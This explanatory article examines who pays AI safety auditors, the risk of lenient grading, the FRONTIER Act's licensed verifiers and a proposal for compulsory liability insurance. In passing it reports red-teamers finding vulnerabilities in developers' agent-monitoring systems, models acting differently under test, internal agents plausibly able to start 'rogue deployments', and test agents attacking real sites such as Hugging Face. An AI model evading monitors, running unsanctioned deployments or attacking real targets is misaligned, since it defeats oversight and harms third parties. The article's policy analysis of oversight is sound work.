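# Who pays the AI safety auditor: lenient grading and the case for mandatory insurance

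## Who checks AI developers today, and who pays them

An AI safety audit is an outside body's check on whether an AI developer manages the dangers of its systems as it claims to, or as a law requires. The most important developers to audit are those that train the most capable general-purpose models, called frontier models, such as Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The dangers include help with biological weapons, break-ins to computer systems, and models that act against the intentions of the people running them. Several American laws and bills of 2026 provide for private firms to do the audits, and in most of these designs the developer chooses its auditor and pays the fee. Critics expect this to lead to lenient grades, and they point to the bond market before 2008, where sellers could shop for the rating they wanted. In July 2026, the law professor Gabriel Weil proposed requiring developers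 to carry liability insurance, so that the insurer would inspect the developer and also pay when its inspection missed something.

Here, "verifier" means any outside body that does this work and reports a judgment, whether it calls itself an auditor, an evaluator or an insurer.

### What a verifier looks at

Most large developers publish a safety plan. METR, a non-profit that studies the most advanced AI systems, lists plans from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, G42, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. In a typical plan, the developer names abilities that would make a model dangerous and promises stronger safeguards once a model has them. A verifier can check whether the developer kept its promises.

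The plan relies on the developer's internal controls, which are the monitoring software, access rules and security measures that should catch a misbehaving model or a thief. One way to check these controls is to attack them. Early in 2026, a METR staff member spent three weeks trying to get past part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves), and discovered several new vulnerabilities. Later that year, another METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research spent three weeks doing the same at OpenAI, with a similar result.

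Checks on AI developers also cover the models themselves, including whether a model can find and exploit a flaw in a bank's software, whether it would help a novice make a pathogen, and whether it behaves differently when it has signs that someone is testing it.

Questions of this last sort call for an *evaluation*, a test of what a model can do or tends to do. An *audit* examines the company, comparing the developer's documents, controls and conduct with a stated standard or with the developer's own published plan. An evaluation is like a crash test of one car, and an audit is like an inspection of the factory's records to check that the maker builds every car the way it built that one. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that testing models cannot replace auditing companies. Test scores miss some risks: a model can do harm inside the company without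 ever reaching a customer, a thief can copy it, and managers under deadline can press the safety team to sign off early.

The same paper grades audits on four levels, according to how much the verifier has to take on trust. At the lowest level the verifier relies heavily on information the company provides, and at the highest it could rule out significant deception by the company. The paper rates the best current practice at the first level and the upper two as not yet feasible. If that rating is right, today's verifiers see mostly what developers choose to show them. The paper has more than forty authors, including Weil himself and staff of METR, a commercial testing firm and an AI insurance start-up. Some of them might therefore supply the audits it recommends, which if anything makes its low rating of present practice more credible.

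### The present suppliers and their terms

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is the supplier whose terms are easiest to establish, and it is funded mainly by donors. METR says it has not accepted funding from AI companies and cannot take donations from employees of frontier developers or donations made at their direction. Its supporters include the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and the UK government's AI Security Institute, and it earns a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office. METR states on its *Featured Research* page that it "does not accept compensation for this work," referring to its risk assessments. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months.

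However, METR openly acknowledges that developers give it access to their models and a significant quantity of free tokens, the units in which they measure and bill model use. METR uses these tokens for evaluations, research and engineering, and would otherwise have to buy them or do without.

METR has gained more control over what it publishes, but not full control. Some of its earlier agreements required it to submit evaluation reports to the company for approval. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning, and waived any right to approve the public report. Each company could still redact or anonymise non-public information about itself. Each could also withdraw without public notice at any point before it had approved such information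 for release.

Apollo Research, best known for studying scheming (when a model pursues hidden aims while appearing to cooperate), works on commercial terms. In January 2026 it announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. According to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), it generally asks the parties it works for to pay a fair market price. It refuses any fee that depends on the result, takes no separate grants or investments from organisations it evaluates, and keeps staff with a financial interest in a developer off that developer's evaluation. It argues that a working evaluation industry, like other established industries, has to pay its people properly. It describes the arrangement as suitable until other mechanisms become promising.

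Apollo's rules address the crudest form of the problem, a bonus for a good grade. They cannot remove the incentive to please clients so that they hire Apollo again. The rules commit Apollo to truthful reporting and let it withhold hazardous details from publication, but they do not cover whether a client may block a report.

Other commercial firms, such as the security company Irregular, also test models for developers, but little is public about their terms. According to Brundage and colleagues, assessments that draw on non-public information are done under individually negotiated contracts that outsiders rarely see. These contracts let developers substantially influence an assessment's timing, scope and publication.

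Governments also run testing bodies, chiefly the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Taxpayers fund them, not developers, but they have tested unreleased models by agreement with the developers. Brundage and colleagues credit the two bodies with finding safety problems that developers then fixed before release. This is decent evidence that outside testing can improve a product, but weaker evidence that testers are candid, because developers have good reason to welcome private bug reports before launch.

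The remaining group is accounting firms and security assessors, which already check companies' accounts and data security, usually for a fee from the company they check. Some now want to do the same for AI. Schellman, a cybersecurity assessment firm, sells accredited AI assurance, as its chief executive discloses in *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026), an opinion piece for Fortune.

### Access as a form of payment

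METR's rule on fees may not solve the whole problem, because evaluators also depend on developers for access. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California State Assembly member who backed the state's new laws on AI auditors, says in Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that evaluators tell her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." She wondered what they avoid saying to keep access and contracts.

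An evaluator can have a reason to grade leniently even if the developer pays it nothing. Its reputation, its research and its appeal to staff and donors all depend on seeing models that the public cannot see. Only the developer can grant that access, and unless a law or a contract binds it, the developer can refuse to grant it again after an unwelcome report. Access therefore gives the developer leverage, as a fee would. That leverage may even be stronger than a fee's, because a firm that loses one paying client can look for another, but only Anthropic can give an evaluator access to Anthropic's non-public models.

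Bauer-Kahan's report is second-hand and names no evaluator. METR's account of its own conduct is better evidence, and it supports the same conclusion. METR writes that its work relies on strong relationships with companies, and that this affected the design of the 2026 exercise and smaller decisions. It offered the silent exit partly for that reason. It set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It also sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. METR still stands by its conclusions, which were not reassuring. It judged that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments," groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission, though not to make them hard to shut down.

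A verifier can, however, publish an unfavourable judgment and be given access again, at least when the developer wants a reputation for openness and the verifier has other sources of income. In May 2026 METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument about the risks of automated AI research and concluded that the company's report did not adequately support its own conclusion. It objected to Anthropic's reliance on a survey about use of the model, citing its sample size and the coarseness and framing of its questions. METR went on to publish a pre-release evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in September, and reviews of two sections of the company's next risk report in October and November. This case does not show whether a smaller firm with one or two large clients could do the same.

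### The demand for checkers in 2026

Demand for verifiers rose sharply in the second half of 2026, after AI agents under test attacked real targets, including the AI company Hugging Face. California enacted standards for private verification organisations and a registry of evaluators. More than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter calling for standards for independent evaluators. According to Jefferson Public Radio, the signatories want developers to rely on evaluators who keep full editorial control and disclose their conflicts of interest. They also want developers to admit several groups at once, with the same access as the company's own safety staff. This would reduce the power a developer has over evaluators through its control of access, because an evaluator that kept quiet about a problem would risk another one reporting it.

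In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic, which he heads, to "embedded evaluators", a team from outside the company with continuing access like an employee's. The team would verify that the company follows its safety practices, report incidents and help assess models during and after training. This is closer to a standing audit than to a test of a finished product. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, called embedded evaluators a good idea and said his company would adopt them too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) reports that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators by November, and he wants legislation to include them.

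In his statement of the commitment, Amodei says the company will grant the access and mentions METR as an example of a suitable evaluator, but he does not say who appoints the team or who pays it. Under its present rules, METR would not charge a fee, though a commercial firm presumably would. Amodei cites the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks as a precedent, but there the regulator picks the supervisor. Unless a regulator also picks the embedded evaluator, that evaluator depends on the company's goodwill more than a visiting one does. The Decoder reports that a policy proposal from Anthropic would require developers to hire an evaluator with no financial ties to them, and would add a system of ratings and assignment to stop them from picking the most lenient one. It also reports that Anthropic has endorsed paying evaluators from a common pool.

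On 29 September, President Trump and executives of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). The accord is one page long, and the president described its approach as "self-policing," according to a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring (*White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026). Each company is to have technical controls, an internal team that checks them, an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether they work, and an independent board committee that receives the reports. The accord does not create a common, government-appointed auditor or prescribe a single testing method (Business Standard, *US AI accord*), so each company has to find its own auditor and, presumably, pay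 for it. The companies will also meet regularly to set the standards.

### Incompetence and leniency

A sudden rise in demand for a young trade creates a risk of badly run tests, regardless of who pays for them. A test of hacking ability should take place in a sealed network with dummy targets. If someone sets up the network wrongly, the model can attack real machines. In 2026, AI agents being tested for their hacking ability attacked business and government websites, Jefferson Public Radio reports, and Amodei writes that incidents similar to the Hugging Face attack, though less severe, happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

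Misconfiguring the test network was incompetence, not leniency. A lenient verifier reports a better result than the evidence supports, whether by falsifying the result, not looking for problems, or settling every doubt in the client's favour. Such a mistake makes nobody look better and can embarrass the developer. The two problems need different remedies. Training, accreditation and technical standards help a verifier that lacks skill, but they do little about a skilled verifier that has reason to overlook problems. That verifier needs to be paid by someone else or penalised for being wrong.

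A developer that is free to choose its verifier may prefer one that lacks the skill to find much, and then get a lenient report that the verifier sincerely believes. Evaluation guidelines from the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, list privacy, mental health, cybersecurity and physical safety among the areas of expertise a proper evaluation may need, and few firms can staff all of them.

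### Liability insurance in plain terms

An insurer that covers an AI developer's liabilities loses money when its inspectors are too lenient or incompetent. The appeal of having insurers check developers is that they have a financial reason to do it well.

Suppose a plumber buys liability insurance, which pays the damages he owes to other people. He pays a *premium* of $800 a year. The policy has a *deductible* of $1,000, which is the part of any claim he pays himself, and a *limit* of $100,000, which is the most the insurer will pay on top of that. A joint he fitted bursts and does $30,000 of damage to the flat below. The plumber pays $1,000 and the insurer pays $29,000. If the water had ruined the whole building and done $250,000 of damage, the insurer would have paid only $100,000. The plumber would have owed the other $150,000, including the deductible, and the neighbours would have borne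 whatever he couldn't pay.

Before selling the policy, the insurer did its *underwriting*, which means it judged the risk, decided whether to take it, and set the price and conditions. It might have looked at the plumber's past claims and asked whether he tests each joint under pressure before he leaves. A faulty batch of joints could also bring the insurer claims from hundreds of plumbers in one winter. To protect itself, it buys *reinsurance*, which is insurance for insurers. Another company takes a share of the premiums and agrees to bear part of the losses.

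Once he has cover, the plumber may start skipping the pressure test, because most of the cost of a leak is no longer his. This is *moral hazard*, the tendency to take less care once someone else bears the loss. Trout (2026) concedes in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* that it is a real danger of insuring AI companies, although he works for a start-up in that business. He says insurers counter it by making safety standards a condition of cover, charging careful customers less, inspecting or monitoring customers, and refusing to pay when a customer has broken the contract, for instance through gross negligence. The deductible also helps, because it still gives the plumber a reason to test the joint.

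## The case for licensed verifiers that developers hire

Supporters of licensed verifiers accept that a developer will choose and pay its verifier. They think a government can keep verifiers honest by deciding which firms may do the work and shutting out those that do it badly. Gillian Hadfield, a scholar of law and economics, and Jack Clark proposed this for AI in 2019 under the name *regulatory markets*, and developed the idea in *Regulatory Markets: The Future of AI Governance* (2023). Clark co-founded Anthropic after the 2019 proposal, and the company would now be a customer in such a market.

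### How a regulatory market works

Hadfield and Clark propose a regulatory market for AI, in which the government decides what result it wants and private firms compete to find ways of achieving it. They think officials lack the specialised knowledge to write good detailed rules, and that companies have this knowledge but would not answer to the public if they regulated themselves.

Suppose a government wants to stop chatbots from helping novices make pathogens. It sets a target, such as allowing useful answers to no more than one in 10,000 dangerous test requests. Private firms apply for licences to enforce the target. One employs biologists to try to get dangerous answers out of a model, and another monitors samples of real conversations. Each developer must hire a licensed firm but can choose the one whose price and methods suit it best. The government runs its own tests on a sample of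 models and withdraws a firm's licence if that firm's clients keep missing the target.

A verifier that passed everyone might win clients for a year or two and then lose its whole business. That risk deters leniency only if the government notices bad results in time and is willing to act on them. Bad results are easier to notice where failures are common. Hadfield and Clark's 2019 paper uses the example of commercial drones, whose accidents a regulator can count. A government can't wait for several AI-assisted pandemics to find out which verifiers were lenient, so for the worst risks it has to judge them by indirect evidence such as test results.

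Dean Ball, who later worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, proposed a voluntary version in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Private bodies, authorised and overseen by the government, would certify developers that chose to take part. In return, certified developers would get protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. Fathom, a non-profit, promotes similar model legislation for states and calls the licensed firms *independent verification organisations*, or IVOs.

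### Why supporters want private firms

Their main reason is that few people have the expertise to attack a frontier model's safeguards or judge a developer's monitoring software, and AI companies pay them far more than a government department can. A private verifier can pay competitive salaries out of its fees, which is also Apollo's argument for charging. The British and American governments have recruited some capable people for their testing bodies, but testing a few models by agreement takes far fewer staff than supervising several companies all year.

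Private verifiers could also respond to new risks faster than Congress, which has moved slowly even on AI bills with support from both parties. Eleven of these bills cleared a House committee in July 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). A verifier could add a test within days of learning about a new kind of attack. But unless someone supervised the changes, it could also quietly drop a test that its clients kept failing.

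Supporters also want verifiers to compete on methods, because nobody yet knows the best way to verify an AI company. Brundage and colleagues rate today's practice as still weak, and a government that made it compulsory might discourage firms from developing something better. With several licensed firms, one might find a way to detect a problem the others had missed.

A developer that picks its own verifier can pick the method least likely to embarrass it and describe the choice as a preference for efficiency. Common standards would make this harder. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association, wants lawmakers to define what an AI audit would measure before they require one, as Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. He suggests drawing on bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization. But the more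 a standard fixes the method, the less verifiers can experiment, and experimentation was one reason for having several of them.

Supporters of private certification can point to Underwriters Laboratories, which has tested electrical products for more than a century. Critics can reply that the credit rating agencies that misjudged mortgage bonds before 2008 also had official recognition.

### The liability shield

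A voluntary scheme needs a reward for joining, since a developer that expects an unwelcome report can stay out. The usual reward is a *liability shield*, a rule that fully or partly protects a certified developer from lawsuits over harm its system causes. Ball's proposal includes one, as did California's SB 813 when it was introduced in 2025. Under that version of the bill, certification would have counted in the developer's favour in lawsuits over personal injury or property damage.

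Supporters say the shield is valuable to a careful company. Courts have hardly begun to decide what reasonable care means for a developer of frontier models, and a jury will judge the company's precautions after an accident has made the danger look obvious. With a certificate, the developer would know in advance what it has to do.

Critics object that a liability shield weakens developers' financial reason to take precautions the verifier doesn't require. Suppose a developer's engineers think of a $4 million precaution that is not on the verifier's list and would reduce the chance of an accident by one percentage point. If an accident would leave the developer owing victims $1 billion without a shield, the precaution saves it $10 million in expected damages and is worth taking. With a complete shield, the developer would owe nothing after an accident, so it would save money by skipping the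 precaution. This is a serious drawback in a field where the engineers usually know about a new danger before the verifier does.

But the shield can be partial. If victims of a certified developer could still expect to recover half of their losses, a precaution that prevents $10 million of expected harm would save the developer $5 million in expected damages. The developer would still take the precaution if it cost $4 million, but not if it cost $7 million. A partial shield thus keeps the incentive to take cheap precautions but removes it for some of the more expensive ones, which the verifier would then have to demand.

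Legislators can limit a shield in several ways. The law could presume that a certified developer took reasonable care but let the victim prove otherwise. It could also withhold protection from a developer that was reckless or misled its verifier. Ball's shield covers only misuse by customers, so it presumably wouldn't apply when an AI agent attacked a company on its own initiative, as in the Hugging Face case.

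None of these limits removes the trade-off. A broader liability shield will persuade more developers to volunteer, but it will also give them less reason to do anything beyond the verifier's list. A government can avoid this trade-off by making verification compulsory, because it then does not need to reward developers for volunteering.

### What the FRONTIER Act would require

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, takes the compulsory approach. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it in July, based on a 269-page draft they had released in June. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction," though he added that it still had flaws. The quote comes from the sponsors' press release, on Capitol Releases, so it is not a neutral sample of opinion.

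The bill covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and it classifies them by their revenue and AI development spending over the preceding 36 months. A *large* developer has revenue above $50 million and spending of at least $1 billion. A *very large* developer has revenue above $5 billion and spending of at least $10 billion. Because a developer has to meet both conditions, a company funded mainly by investors could avoid the stricter duties. One that spent $15 billion and had $3 billion in revenue would count as large, not very large, and with only $40 million in revenue it would not count as large either. The official in charge, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, could raise these thresholds but not lower them.

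The bill then sets up two separate checks.

| | Annual compliance audit | Ongoing IVO assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Large and very large | Very large only |
| Question | Did the developer follow its own safety plan? | Are the plan and the safeguards good enough? |
| Who chooses the verifier | The developer | The developer, from licensed firms |
| Rule on fees | Payment may not depend on the result | None in the bill |
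| Independence | Neither side may have a financial interest in the other | The Under Secretary writes the rules |
| Who receives the report first | The developer | The government and the developer together |
| Special protection of the verifier from lawsuits | None | Nearly complete for catastrophic harm |

A developer could pass the annual audit by following a weak plan. The bill limits this by having the Under Secretary set minimum requirements for the plans and by requiring very large developers to satisfy an IVO that their precautions are adequate. The IVO's assessment also covers models that the company uses only internally.

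The bill's test of adequacy is loose. Precautions are acceptable if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its *catastrophic risk*, which roughly means the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The verifier has to consider the probability and size of both the benefits and the risks. A model with $100 billion of anticipated benefits and a 10 percent chance of causing a $500 billion disaster has an expected loss of $50 billion. On a simple reading it passes, even though most people would consider a one-in-ten chance of such a disaster unacceptable.

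This test also makes leniency easy to hide, because nobody can measure the danger or the economic benefits well. A verifier could underestimate the first or overestimate the second, and either error would help the developer that hired it. Hadfield and Clark wanted the government to choose the outcome and leave the methods to the market, but here the government has chosen a balance between two quantities that the verifier itself estimates.

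### How an assessment would run

The IVO would decide how often to report, with a minimum of once every six months. It would send each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not bargain over a finished report before the government saw it. This is a considerable improvement on current practice. The companies in METR's 2026 exercise could withdraw silently, but under the bill a very large developer could not opt out. It could redact the public version if it justified the redactions, but the government could still read the full report. If the developer materially restricted the IVO's access, the IVO would have to disclose that in its report.

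After receiving a report, the developer has 14 days to tell the IVO what it has done or intends to do about the recommended corrections. The IVO then has a week to say whether that is enough, and the developer must forward that opinion to the Under Secretary. If the IVO concludes between reports that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds, it has seven days to report this. It has 72 hours to alert the Secretary of Commerce to an imminent catastrophic risk, and the Secretary can then suspend the model's development or use.

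The bill leaves a gap between routine advice and an emergency. Section 5, which governs IVOs, requires a developer to respond to recommended corrections but not to carry them out. A developer that failed to file its responses would face penalties of up to $1 million a day, but it could avoid penalties under that section by promptly explaining why it would do nothing. The bill calls for regulations on when corrective action becomes mandatory, which the Under Secretary could use to close part of the gap.

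### Getting and losing a licence

A firm that wants to be an IVO submits a plan to the Under Secretary. The plan sets out the firm's tests and methods, its procedure for prescribing corrections, its staff's qualifications, and how it will keep up with changes in the technology. Before granting a licence, the Under Secretary must find that every element of the plan is adequate and that the firm has demonstrated its independence from the AI industry.

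Under the bill, officials have to decide in advance whether a firm's methods will work, whereas in a pure regulatory market the government judges only results. Judging methods requires much of the expertise that the government lacks, which was a reason for using private firms. The bill allows panels of outside experts to advise on licences, which would help, but many of the people qualified probably have ties to a developer or an applicant.

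The Under Secretary must revoke an IVO's licence after finding that its plan was materially misleading, or that it departed from the plan so far that it could no longer do its job properly. Losing independence, using outdated methods or breaching section 5 also leads to revocation.

An IVO loses its licence if models it verified turn out not to meet the bill's standard. This ground for revocation comes closest to Hadfield and Clark's idea because it depends on results. The IVO can keep its licence by showing that it reported the problem and recommended adequate corrections, and that the models fell short because the developer didn't make them. This defence gives an IVO a good reason to put its doubts in writing, even if its client would prefer a clean report. It might also encourage IVOs to recommend every correction they can think of, so that one of them covers whatever goes wrong.

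### Who pays an IVO, and who can sue it

The bill requires a very large developer to "retain" an IVO, which in ordinary usage means hiring and paying it. It does not set a fee or create a fund that could pay the IVO instead. The ban on fees that depend on the result applies to the annual auditor, but section 5 has no similar ban for IVOs, even though they make the more important judgment.

The Under Secretary would have 180 days after enactment to write rules on IVOs' conflicts of interest and sources of funding. The rules could repeat the ban and go further. They would also have to define independence from the AI industry for a firm whose licensed work comes entirely from AI developers. Under the bill, IVOs would audit the independence of their own staff and leadership.

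Section 5 does not fix the length of an engagement or stop a developer from replacing its IVO. A developer could approach several licensed firms before choosing one, and could decline to renew the contract after a critical report. The government would still have the report, but other firms would know that the firm that wrote it had lost the client. Scott Franklin, a Republican co-sponsor, says the bill focuses on "the handful of companies" at the frontier, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). In a market that small, losing one client could cost an IVO a large part of its income.

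The sponsors evidently saw some danger here, because the bill would have the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, report every year on the market for IVOs and any threats to their independence. These reports could lead to better rules, but they would not change anyone's incentives in the meantime.

Section 5 of the bill gives licensed IVOs immunity from lawsuits over catastrophic harm from the models they assess. The only exception is for death or serious physical injury that an IVO causes by wilful misconduct, which the victim must prove by clear and convincing evidence. The bill takes its definition of wilful misconduct from a federal statute that protects the makers of vaccines and other emergency medical products, and even recklessness does not meet that definition. An IVO that followed the bill and all the applicable regulations and recommendations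 is not liable as a matter of law.

The exception does not cover property damage. If a model that an IVO had carelessly approved did $20 billion of damage to banks and power companies without physically injuring anyone, they could recover nothing from the IVO. As worded, the immunity seems to apply only to catastrophic harm, so the same IVO might have to defend itself in court over a smaller accident. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* does not mention the immunity in its account of section 5.

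There is a reasonable case for some protection from lawsuits, because a specialist firm with a few dozen employees could not pay for a catastrophe, and the risk of being sued for one might keep competent firms out of the market. But legislators could have capped damages instead, which would have left the IVO with some money at stake. As it stands, an IVO that makes a careless and disastrous mistake can lose its licence and its reputation, but it does not have to compensate anyone. Accounting firms, by contrast, can be sued by investors who relied on their audits.

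The bill does not give developers a liability shield and leaves generally applicable state laws in force, so victims could presumably still sue the developer for negligence. The objection that certification replaces the developer's own incentive to be careful therefore has little force against this bill, though the verifier's incentive is weaker than the developer's.

### The states and the bill's prospects

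Illinois was the first state to require annual independent audits of whether frontier developers comply with its safeguards. The audits begin in 2028, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic took part in negotiations over the law, SB 315. Their involvement probably made the law easier to pass, and it means two of the companies facing audits helped shape the audit rules.

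Other states have tried lighter approaches. Connecticut chose a pilot programme. California's governor signed an amended SB 813 on 9 September 2026, and the state's AB 1405 deals with the registration of AI auditors. A registry lets the public see who the auditors are, but it does not by itself change who hires or pays them.

As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would prevent states from placing new substantive obligations on developers concerning third-party auditing and verification. Trahan's office names the Illinois law as one of the clause's targets. A state scheme that offered voluntary certification might survive, since it would not oblige developers to do anything.

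Trahan has since changed her position. On 19 November she published an outline that would keep stronger state laws in force, as Broadband Breakfast reports in *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The outline would also expand independent verification and let federal officials order developers to correct inadequate safeguards, which would deal with the gap in section 5. At the end of November she had not released the full text, so it was unclear whether the IVOs' immunity would change or whether there would be any rules on their fees.

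The original bill has three sponsors from each party, and the House referred it to two committees the day it was introduced, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Obernolte told an industry conference in September that he hoped for a hearing in November and possibly a floor vote in December. But the bill will lapse if it has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January, and Democrats will control both chambers of the next one. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to her changes. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat who joins the House leadership in January, is also drafting a bill on AI testing and auditing, which may become a rival, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

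If Congress passed the bill, the Under Secretary would first have six months to write the licensing rules. The requirement to hire an IVO would take effect a year after the Under Secretary first licensed a firm with capacity to take on clients. If no such firm qualified, the requirement would never take effect.

State legislatures may act before Congress does. Doug Fiefia, a Republican member of the Utah House, doubts that Congress will pass a comprehensive AI law within a year. According to Keith, Fiefia said on a panel in December that Utah lawmakers were considering whether to require audits, and how to keep an auditor independent if the company it checks also chooses and pays it.

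## The case for making insurers the verifiers

In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, Weil (2026) proposes making insurers the verifiers. Developers would still choose and pay them, but an insurer that misjudged a developer would have to help pay for the damage. Weil teaches at the University of Houston, and his biography lists no tie to an insurance company.

He agrees with Hadfield, Clark and Ball that private specialists can judge AI systems better than officials can. But he doubts that licensing will keep the specialists honest, because a government with enough expertise to catch lenient verifiers would need private specialists much less.

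### How the proposal would work

Under Weil's plan, the government sets the minimum insurance each developer must carry, which can vary with the developer's circumstances. It also checks that insurers have enough capital to pay claims and follow the industry's usual rules of conduct. Officials do not have to decide whether any particular model is safe.

That judgment falls to the insurer, which must assess the danger before it can set a price. It can employ the same kind of specialists an IVO would, or hire an independent evaluation firm. A firm such as Apollo would then be working for a client that loses money if the report is too favourable. Weil expects insurers to base prices on what they can observe before anything goes wrong, such as how much computing went into a model, how it performed in capability and safety evaluations, and how widely the developer deploys it. Where the evidence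 is unclear, the insurer charges more. He calls this surcharge "a tax on opacity and misalignment," since a developer could reduce it by making its systems easier to examine.

The insurer also attaches conditions to the policy. It might require the developer to test hacking agents only on a network that an outside engineer has inspected. Because the insurer can lose money for as long as the policy runs, it has a reason to keep monitoring the developer. It can also refuse to continue cover until the developer fixes a problem.

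Each policy would cover all of the developer's operations for a year. Routine model updates would fall under the existing policy, but after a large change the insurer would reassess the risk and set new terms. Weil's examples of large changes are a new frontier training run, a model with abilities beyond those the insurer evaluated, and a decision to release a model's *weights*, the numbers that let anyone who downloads them run and alter the model.

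Developers would get no liability shield, and Weil wants them to bear part of the losses themselves, to limit moral hazard.

Weil also answers people who cite Underwriters Laboratories in support of licensed verifiers. Fire insurers backed the laboratory when it began in 1894, because they had to pay when faulty wiring burned a building down, and Weil thinks it earned its authority while it answered to them. Manufacturers now pay for its tests, much as developers would pay an IVO. He thinks this still works because an appliance's buyer is usually the person it might hurt, and so wants an honest test. A rogue AI agent, by contrast, can attack a company that never bought anything from the agent's developer.

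### A worked example

If a developer has a 10 percent chance each year of causing a $500 million loss, an insurer that covers all of it would pay an average of $50 million a year in claims. The insurer therefore has to charge at least that much, before running costs and profit.

A safeguard costing $10 million a year would halve the chance of the loss and save $25 million in expected claims. The insurer could offer to cut the premium by $20 million if the developer adopted it. The developer would then gain $10 million a year and the insurer $5 million.

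If the insurer misjudges the developer and believes the chance of a loss is already 5 percent, it charges a premium of only $25 million. On average, it pays no claims in nine years out of ten and $500 million in the tenth, so it loses an average of $25 million a year. An auditor that made the same error would collect a fee every year and pay nothing, unless someone exposed the error and clients or a licensing authority punished the auditor.

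However, the insurer might not discover its error for a long time. It has a 59 percent chance of having no claims in the first five years, during which the policy would look profitable. The prospect of a $500 million claim gives the insurer a strong reason to investigate before it sells the policy, but it will learn little from its early results about whether it investigated well.

The insurer can also offer the discount only if it can check that the safeguard exists and works. Otherwise it has to charge the same premium either way, and a fully insured developer would spend $10 million on the safeguard and save nothing. A deductible would help only if it were large. Halving the chance of a loss would save the developer $5 million a year with a $100 million deductible, which is less than the safeguard costs, but $12.5 million with a $250 million deductible, which is enough to justify it.

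### Why the insurance has to be compulsory

Many developers would not buy this much cover voluntarily. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) explains why, using the example of a person who owns $30,000 and could cause an accident that leaves him owing $100,000. He is *judgment-proof*, meaning he can't pay the damages a court could award. Since he can lose only $30,000, he treats the accident as if it would cost that much. If he bought full insurance, seven-tenths of his premium would pay for damages he would never have had to pay himself.

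The developer in the example would face the same choice if it were a start-up with only $100 million. Going without insurance would cost it $10 million a year on average, because it has a 10 percent chance of losing everything. Full cover would cost $50 million, and four-fifths of that would protect the victims. The start-up would also reject the $10 million safeguard, because it would save only $5 million.

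In Shavell's model, a company that cares only about its average return never buys insurance against a harm greater than its assets. A company that dislikes risk might buy some insurance, but not if its assets are below a certain level.

A law can change this by making insurance a condition of doing business. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, gives the example of a person who owns $100,000 and has a 1 percent chance of causing $1 million of harm. Without insurance, his expected payment to victims is $1,000. If the law makes him buy $500,000 of cover, his premium is $5,000, which is closer to the $10,000 of harm he can be expected to cause. He may then decide the activity isn't worth it. If he goes ahead, he has more reason to be careful, because reducing the risk by a tenth of a percentage point takes $500 off his premium, whereas without insurance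 it would have saved him only $100.

Compulsory insurance makes a policyholder more careful only if the insurer can observe how careful he is. If it can't, his premium stays the same whatever he does, and he takes less care than he would have without insurance. This is true even of someone whom an accident would bankrupt with or without insurance, because paying the premium leaves him with less to lose. Shavell finds that when insurers can't observe care, it may be better to require people to own a minimum amount of assets before they take up the activity.

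He adds that compulsory cover tends to be a bad idea when a company's victims are its own customers, because customers will pay more for a safer product. Full compulsory cover is desirable when the victims are strangers, the company can borrow against its future profits to pay the premium, and insurers can observe how much care the company takes. The first two conditions fit the cases that worry Weil, in which AI systems harm outsiders and developers can raise tens of billions of dollars. But Shavell's model also assumes that insurers can pay what they have promised, which would not be true of the worst AI disasters.

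The argument is also weaker for rich developers. A company with $50 billion could pay for a $500 million loss itself, so the safeguard would save it $25 million a year in expected damages, and it would have reason to adopt the safeguard without an insurer. Weil limits the compulsory cover to harms that private insurers can afford, and the richest developers can afford many of those too, although he points out that the greatest harms from AI could far exceed what the companies would fetch in liquidation.

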